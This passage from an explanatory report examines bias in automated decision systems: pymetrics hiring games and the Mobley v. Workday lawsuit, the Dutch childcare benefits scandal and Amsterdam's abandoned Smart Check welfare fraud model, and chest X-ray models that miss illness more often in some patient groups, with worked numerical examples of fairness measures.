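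Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the argument that using a variety of algorithms leads to better hiring. In a model that Raghavan developed with Jon Kleinberg, two firms each choose between their own algorithm and a more accurate public one. Each firm may do better with the public algorithm whatever the other does, but together they would hire better people if both used their own, because two separate judgements contain more information than one shared judgement. A vendor could try to keep that advantage by combining many algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible.

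The fixed number of jobs is a good argument against the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but a weaker response to someone the software keeps rejecting. Hedden and Raghavan mainly consider firms that hire down a ranked list, where a runner-up at one firm has a good chance at the next. The pymetrics models instead applied a fixed cut-off before a person looked at the application, so someone just below it at one employer could easily be below it at another.

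Hedden and Raghavan also expect any decent algorithm to respond when a candidate improves. A new qualification would not have changed a person's stored game results, and someone who played badly one day was stuck with those results for most of a year. This might be acceptable if the games predicted job performance well. If they did not, the same applicants lost out repeatedly for no good reason, even if others got the jobs instead.

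Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect. One agreement with pymetrics gave researchers evidence about 156 employers, but this advantage depends on the vendor giving outsiders access.

### Missing information

Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because employers could choose not to let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total harm, since they could not count applicants of unknown race or test positions where too few people had reported theirs. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the size of the gap at any one position is less certain, because people who report their race may do better or worse in the games than those who don't.

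The study did not test whether the games predict performance, so the researchers could not judge whether an employer could defend them as relevant to the job. They also did not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not tell whether it might have built one that worked as well with a smaller gap.

The records stop at the recommendation, so they do not show whom employers interviewed or hired. Some earlier studies found that following an algorithm's advice led to better or less conventional hires, but another found that people made more discriminatory choices with algorithmic recommendations than without them.

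Stanford HAI's summary says the tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the evidence. To show an increase, the researchers would have needed to know how the same employers chose applicants without the games. The experiment with made-up applications found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, which is close to the 10.6% at pymetrics. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the experiment isolated the effect of a name, while the pymetrics figure includes every reason one group might score lower than another.

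The results may not apply to other vendors, especially those that screen résumés, or to current pymetrics models. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment. Checking the analysis would require the vendor's cooperation, because the researchers' access ended in December 2025 and their agreement required them to delete the data. The researchers worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share records, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

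### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California could help settle whether a company that sells screening software is liable when the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its tools and got none. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which does not require intent.

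One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The complaint also alleges that Workday's platform uses pymetrics models trained only on an employer's current staff. Workday's lawyers told the court that the feature only connects employers to other companies' AI tools. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records both positions without deciding between them.

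Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In an earlier ruling, the court found it plausible that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The standard for such an order is low, and its main effect was to let Mobley's lawyers notify other applicants.

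Workday has since lost most of its attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 the court held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. But the court dismissed a disability claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer, because the plaintiffs did not explain in their complaint how software could detect either. They then alleged that gaps in employment and similar signs could act as proxies for illness.

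In June the court let that revised claim proceed, along with claims under California law from people who live outside the state, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. The court dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had raised it too late.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age,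 because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument based only on the number of rejections, and most job applications are unsuccessful anyway. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made about 27 million offers, or roughly 8 for every 100 applications. But the similar outcomes don't rule out discrimination, because the plaintiffs all belong to the allegedly disadvantaged groups. Ruling it out would require comparing selection rates between groups, with the features on and off.

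The pymetrics study could help either side. It shows that a vendor's overall figures can hide large gaps at particular positions, which supports the plaintiffs' demand for scrutiny. It also shows that gaps can vary greatly between positions, which could support Workday's argument that each employer configures the software differently and that Workday's role can only be judged job by job. If the court agrees with Workday, applicants may have to bring their claims separately, and few could afford the analysis needed to prove one.

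No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear arguments on both motions on March 9, 2027.

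## Welfare fraud models in the Netherlands

Dutch welfare offices began scoring applicants for signs of fraud more than 20 years ago. An early system, the Fraud Scorecard, rated people in Amsterdam, Leiden and other cities partly by sex, education, neighbourhood and whether they had children. Later, the national tax authority gave parents a higher risk score if they were not Dutch citizens, and the scandal over its treatment of families brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam tried to avoid the same mistakes with a model called Smart Check. The city tested it for bias, corrected it and tried it on real applications in 2023, but new biases appeared and the city abandoned it.

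### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for some of the poorest families. It pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement later and reclaims any excess. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a model to pick out applications likely to contain errors. Its developers compared past correct and incorrect applications and assigned points to several dozen risk factors. One was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

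The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to parents with the highest scores and passed their files to a civil servant, who could not see why the score was high. A missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share was enough for the authority to stop the benefit and demand back everything it had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros.

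The model helped determine which parents came under suspicion, but the authority's rules put those parents in debt. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Poorer families owed more because they had received more in benefits. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue even parents who had done nothing wrong.

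According to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the model's odds of selecting people of foreign descent were 8.39 times as high as for others in 2014 and 5.74 times as high in 2018. If the model had selected 2% of other parents, an odds ratio of 5.74 would mean it selected about 10.5% of parents of foreign descent. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, so the citizenship question may account for only part of the gap.

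The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because the model gave people higher scores for being non-citizens. Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority called the tax authority's use of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". The tax authority should have deleted these records in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in 2018. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The regulator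 later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy penalties.

Nobody has a reliable count of the families harmed. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

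In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. The ministry replied that it could not give a number without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC's sources said these payments had delayed help for people the government really had wronged.

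Compensation is still unfinished. In September 2026, one foundation that handles claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month, but it needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

### How Smart Check scored applicants

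When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the person's home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated and save €2.4 million a year.

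The city let journalists from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examine the model and its documentation. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required some trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce all its earlier results.

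Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who first checked whether the flag was justified.

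The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation.

Amsterdam's main test of fairness used the false positive share rather than the false positive rate. The share is the number of people the model wrongly flags divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the choice matters. The base rates in the last row follow from the other figures.

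| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection rate** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **False positive share** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **False positive rate** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Precision** | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| **Base rate** | 47% | 60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag was more likely to be correct for them. The COMPAS scores in Florida produced the same kind of conflict between measures, for the same mathematical reason.

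The city argued that its measure spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The measure is also practical because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags. However, it can hide differences between groups in how often the model flags people who have done nothing wrong. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group in the table, the false positive rate would still have been about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

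### The bias found before launch

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

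The city then measured its caseworkers' errors too, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with Western nationalities, 40 of whose cases were investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whose cases were. A common method gives these weights:

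| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so an input that is useful only as a proxy for nationality does not improve the model's predictions.

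Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern, and in testing they almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But they also widened the gap in precision and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently. Still, internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead.

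The Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, had already objected. Its advice led the city to drop age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality could leave the model biased against a smaller group, such as migrant women.

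### The live pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse and from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

In the pilot, Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model sent more people to investigators than the old process had, although the city had built it to send fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The comparison with caseworkers is rough because, according to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, which left no side-by-side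 results.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he "would have found it very difficult to justify" continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

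The register entry lists the algorithm as out of use. But the entry, last updated in September 2025, still described the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, without taking the pilot into account.

### Why the correction failed

The training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. If caseworkers need stronger grounds to investigate one group than another, the investigations will misrepresent both. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people apply, and 100 applications in each group contain serious errors.

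| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with serious errors | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Applications investigated | 100 | 50 |
| Errors found | 40 | 30 |
| Error rate among those investigated | 40% | 60% |

The caseworkers needlessly investigate 60 Dutch applicants and only 20 non-Dutch ones. Yet a model trained on their files would rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier, because a larger share of the non-Dutch people investigated had made errors. This may explain why Amsterdam's caseworkers and its first model had opposite biases. The base rates of 47% and 60% fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real difference between the groups. The city could have learned which was right only by investigating some people whom nobody suspected.

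Missing outcomes also affect tests of the finished model. When it flags someone, an investigation shows whether the flag was right, but if it passes over someone who made an error, that error may never be found. If the city had retrained the model on its own flags, that could have created a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

More than half the training cases merited investigation, while the old process had flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high, which probably explains why it flagged so many for investigation at a threshold of 0.56. Lighthouse thinks raising the threshold could easily have solved this problem, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

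The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. The developers had set the weights to cancel a large gap in past data. If the gap was smaller among 2023 applicants, the same weights would have shifted the errors onto Dutch applicants. Corrections to medical imaging models can fail similarly at a new hospital.

Amsterdam had some warning of this. In 2020 a researcher working at the city compared several methods for making algorithms fairer and concluded that they "don't always deliver on their promises", according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS. She found that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

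Chance may also have played a part. If a model wrongly flags a proportion r of the n people in a group who have done nothing wrong, the standard error of that rate is:

standard error = √[ r(1 − r)/n ]

The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured rate. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10 of 50 people in a small group and 160 of 800 in a large one.

| | Small group | Large group |
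|---|---|---|
| People with nothing wrong | 50 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Standard error | 5.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Likely range of the true rate | 9% to 31% | 17% to 23% |

The small group's true rate could be less than half the large group's, or one and a half times as high. If it stayed at 20% and the city tested two separate sets of 50 people from that group, the results would differ by at least 12 percentage points about one time in six. A group could therefore appear to do better than average in one test and worse in the next, even if nothing had changed.

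Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, making the women's rate 22% higher. The test for comparing two rates gives a z of about 1.4, which is too low to rule out chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 24.4% and 20%, the same relative gap, z would be about 2.1, just high enough. De Koning's extra year would have brought in several times as many applications and made the estimates much more precise, but some people in the test would have faced needless investigations.

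### Whether to try again

Amsterdam's project can be seen as a success for careful testing, because the city looked for bias before the model could affect anyone, ran a short trial, and stopped when the results were bad. The tax authority used nationality for years and gave parents no way to find out why it suspected them. Rotterdam, which also used a welfare fraud model, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

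Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that cancelling it meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

De Zwart believes testing could not have saved the project, because it is wrong to judge people by data about other people's past behaviour. He suggests using an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not claimed it, where a mistake would do the person very little harm. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who helped develop Smart Check, now completely rules out using AI to assess welfare applications.

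In May 2026 a national advisory body, the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, took a similar position and called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab co-chaired the inquiry, and Amsterdam had consulted his laboratory about Smart Check. He said nobody had convincingly shown that profiling works. In the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), he recommends random checks or, where possible, checking everyone. If the government still wants to use profiling, he says, it should first prove that a system is effective and does not discriminate.

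The commission's influence is uncertain. That same month, the home affairs minister refused to make the commission's self-assessment test for discrimination compulsory for public bodies, despite a parliamentary motion, according to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026).

Ghebreab also says research has found random checks at least as effective as profiling. That seems doubtful for Amsterdam if effectiveness means finding fraud. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would uncover about 30 frauds and trouble about 970 other people. Caseworkers who choose which applications to check have a much higher success rate, although they look for errors as well as fraud.

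Random checks are better justified as a source of evidence. Even a modest number would show how often each group actually makes errors, which would give the city a fair standard for judging its caseworkers and any future model. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model without this information, and still needs it to find out how unfair its present system is.

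## Models that read medical images

AI models can detect disease in X-rays, skin photographs and other medical images, or select which images a doctor should look at first. If a model labels an ill patient as healthy, that patient may wait longer for treatment. In 2021 researchers reported that chest X-ray models made this mistake more often with women, Black patients and several other groups. These models were built for research, like those in nearly all the studies below, so the results do not directly measure any product that hospitals use.

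### Ill patients labelled as healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, used three large public collections of X-rays.

| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 64,740 |
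| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 |

The researchers trained a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, on each dataset and on all three combined. The network used only the images to estimate the probability of various diseases and of "no finding", which means that none of them is present. Software extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' written reports.

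The researchers set one threshold for all patients and compared groups by their underdiagnosis rate:

underdiagnosis rate = ill patients labelled "no finding" ÷ all ill patients

Only the Boston data included race and insurance. In that data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even higher for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women.

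In the NIH data, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and people over 80. Those results are less reliable because the test images included only 37 "no finding" cases from people over 80. The NIH hospital is also unusual because it admits only patients with illnesses its scientists are studying.

Groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. The models therefore leaned towards calling these groups healthy, since simply being less accurate for them should have produced more errors of both kinds. Yet a "no finding" label was more likely to be correct for women than for men, and for younger people than for older ones, partly because younger people were less often ill. Court risk scores in Florida produced a similar conflict between error rates and precision, the share of labels that are correct.

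### How much the mix of patients explains

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not show whether the models were biased. The groups differed in age and in how many people were ill. Among women under 40 in the Stanford data, 21% of images from Black patients and 15% of images from White patients were labelled "no finding". Among women over 40, the figures were 9% and 7%.

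Such differences can produce unequal error rates even if a model interprets every image correctly. Suppose a faint shadow appears in 30% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, whatever their age, and all other images are easy to read. The model can estimate a patient's age, and it reports illness if the probability of illness is at least 75%.

| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
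|---|---|---|
| Ill | 800 | 400 |
| Ill, with a faint shadow | 240 | 120 |
| Healthy, with a faint shadow | 20 | 60 |
| Probability that a patient with a shadow is ill | 92% | 67% |
| Label for patients with a shadow | Ill | No finding |
| **Underdiagnosis rate** | 0% | 30% |

The probabilities are right for both groups, but the single threshold makes the model miss 120 ill younger patients. Lowering it to 60% would identify all of them but also cause 60 false alarms. Developers can correct such gaps by adjusting thresholds or changing how much each group counts in training.

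Wrong labels are harder to correct. Suppose doctors overlook illness in 20 of 100 ill patients in one group, and the records list those 20 as healthy. Judged against those records, a model that misses the same 20 people will look perfect, while one that correctly identifies all 100 will appear to have raised 20 false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues drew their training and test images from the same records, so any such errors would be in both. Bernhardt and colleagues thought relabeling the images was the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

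In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), the three critics and a fourth researcher then measured how much the mix of patients mattered. They trained similar models on the Boston and Stanford data and tested each one first on the original mix of patients, then on a resampled set in which the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The table shows how often the models labelled ill patients "no finding" and how often they missed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

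| Error and dataset | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill but labelled "no finding", Boston | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Ill but labelled "no finding", Stanford | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion missed, Boston | Original | 16% | 16% | 21% |
| | Resampled | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion missed, Stanford | Original | 23% | 22% | 29% |
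| | Resampled | 22% | 20% | 28% |

The critics were largely right about "no finding", since most of the racial gap disappeared when the groups were alike in age and disease, but the gap in missed effusions hardly changed. Black patients also had fewer false alarms for effusion, which suggests a threshold set too high for them rather than a model unable to read their images.

Resampling helps explain a gap, but it does not protect patients. A hospital with the Boston mix of patients would still see the original rates, and 25% of its ill Black patients would be labeled "no finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that groups should have equal underdiagnosis rates even when disease is more common in one of them, because a missed illness does the same harm in any group.

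Label quality remains a problem for both sides. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that labelling software had marked "no finding". The label was correct for only 64.1% of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for the oldest patients, which may explain part of the age gap. The radiologist saw only the written reports, so the check could not reveal illnesses that the original doctors had missed.

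### Recognising race from a scan

A model can use a patient's race even if nobody enters it, because scans contain information about race that doctors cannot see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that identifies Black patients, this is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen Black patient higher than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

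In predicting patients' race, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Chest X-ray models still worked on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three experienced radiologists did little better than chance when judging race from 480 chest X-rays.

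Gichoya and colleagues found no simple explanation for how the models identified a patient's race from medical images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diseases with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. Removing bone density information from the images made little difference, and the models usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They could still identify race after the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

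This makes it very hard to remove race by editing the image. But the result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested the same task on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and did not transfer well between hospitals. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

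### Why recognition does not prove biased diagnosis

Researchers often test whether a diagnostic model contains information about race by replacing its last layer. The early layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines these into a diagnosis. The researchers keep the features and train a new last layer to predict race. If it succeeds, the features contain information about race, though the original last layer may have ignored it.

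Suppose a model has two features, x and y. It diagnoses disease from x + y, while race is related to x − y.

| | x | y | Disease score (x + y) | Race score (x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Patient 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

A model can give two patients of different races the same diagnostic score even when a new last layer could tell them apart by race. Glocker and colleagues therefore argue that testing a model by replacing its last layer can rule out the use of race but cannot prove it.

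In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, researchers took models built to measure breast density from mammograms and retrained the last part to predict race. The AUC was about 0.8 whether the original training images came from women of one race or several. A model trained on images from only one race cannot have learned a link between race and density, so its features must encode race for some other reason.

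Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that their work "did not establish new disparities in AI model performance by race". They also say that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but their experiments do not establish this. To support that claim, researchers need to show that a model's errors change when it has less information about race.

### How a shortcut forms

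A model that does use race or age to make a diagnosis may be relying on a shortcut. Objects in a picture are a simpler example. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a collection of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic's photographs often included a ruler, because its doctors were tracking the growth of tumours. Suppose each clinic supplied 1,000 images, and a ruler appeared in all of the cancer clinic's images and none of the general clinic's.

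| | Cancer clinic, ruler | General clinic, no ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 800 | 100 |
| Harmless | 200 | 900 |

A ruler is easier to detect than the irregular edge of a tumour. A model that calls every image with a ruler malignant is right about 1,700 of the 2,000 images and finds 800 of the 900 cancers. If the developers test it on more images from the same clinics, it will do just as well, because those images contain the same rulers. But if patients photograph their own skin with a phone and no ruler, the model will find no cancers.

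One skin cancer model learned to associate doctors' pen marks with malignancy and produced 40% more false positives on images with marks, according to the Jerusalem Post.

Age, sex or race can work like the ruler. Suppose a model is trained on data from a hospital where enlarged hearts are common among older patients and rare among younger ones. If the model can judge age from an X-ray, it may diagnose older patients on weaker evidence than younger ones. This may improve its accuracy at that hospital while causing it to miss more younger patients with the condition. At a hospital where age and enlarged hearts are less closely linked, the model will make the same adjustment without the gain in accuracy.

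Deciding what counts as a shortcut can be hard. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, but a link between race and disease may reflect poverty, which varies from place to place.

### Corrections at another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the patient characteristic, the correction method and the training settings. For each model, they measured how well its features predicted a characteristic such as race and how much its rate of missed illness differed between groups.

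Models whose features contained more demographic information generally had larger gaps. For "no finding", the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined (1 is a perfect correlation). It was 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Some age gaps reached 30 percentage points.

Some training settings might increase both the demographic information a model encodes and its gaps between groups, so a correlation across models does not prove that one causes the other. Correcting the models provides stronger evidence. One method trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the first network's features, while training the first network to make that guess fail. Another gives extra weight in training to whichever group has the worst results. On new images from the same hospital, these methods could close the gaps in how often the models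 missed illness, with little loss of overall accuracy.

The corrections were much less reliable elsewhere. The researchers tested the Boston models on X-rays from other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic they looked at, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over much better, so a hospital could see that a model worked well on average and wrongly assume that it was still fair.

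A gap between groups can open at a new site even if every group gets worse results there. One model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" had no significant gap in underdiagnosis between women and men at Stanford. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of 3.2 points. Amsterdam's welfare model also lost its apparent fairness when applied to new people, although the city had corrected it with a different method.

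Yang, Zhang and colleagues then asked how a developer should choose a model without data from the hospital that will use it. The model with the smallest gap in Boston was often a poor choice. On average, models with the least demographic information in their features had smaller gaps elsewhere. This finding is useful, but the evidence on race is limited because only the Boston and Stanford datasets recorded it.

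### Equal results that are worse for everyone

Some researchers object to making error rates equal across groups at all, because the easiest way to do so is often to make the model less accurate for the group it served better. Critics call this levelling down. A model that gives every patient the same score, for example, has equal error rates but can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

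Zhang and colleagues found this problem in chest X-rays. They compared nine training methods, including several that penalise differences between groups:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × difference between groups

Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible. If λ is zero, only accuracy matters, and as λ grows, equality matters more. With a large enough λ, the gaps between ethnic groups in the Boston data disappeared, but the models became less accurate for every group and their probabilities became less reliable. No method did better for the worst-off group than training the model on equal numbers of images from each group.

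Suppose two groups each include 100 ill patients, and a hospital can choose between these models.

| | Illness found in group A | Illness found in group B | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Equalised model | 75 | 75 | 50 |

The second model has no gap, but it misses 20 more ill people, including five more in the group the correction was supposed to help. Zhang and colleagues suggest aiming for minimax fairness instead, which means choosing the model whose worst-off group has the lowest error. In the example, that is the ordinary model. They also point out that some gaps have a medical explanation. For example, older patients may have several diseases at once, and their X-rays are harder to read.

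These results seem to conflict with those of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who closed gaps without losing much accuracy. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues tried to equalise both missed illness and false alarms, whereas Yang's team later looked mainly at missed illness. They also found that as the "no finding" models became more equal in missed illness, their calibration differed more between groups, so the same score was less likely to mean the same risk for everyone.

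Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalise rates of missed illness without retraining the model. But the Boston data have six racial categories, two sexes, five age bands and three types of insurance, or 180 combinations. Many would contain too few patients to set a reliable threshold, and the hospital would need to know each patient's race and insurance before interpreting the scan.

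Levelling down, or narrowing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group, is a strong objection to judging a model only by the size of its gap. It does not justify leaving a gap alone when better labels or more images could improve results for the worse-off group. When developers publish each group's error rates before and after a correction, it is easy to see whether the worse-off group improved or the better-off group got worse.

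### Newer models and training methods

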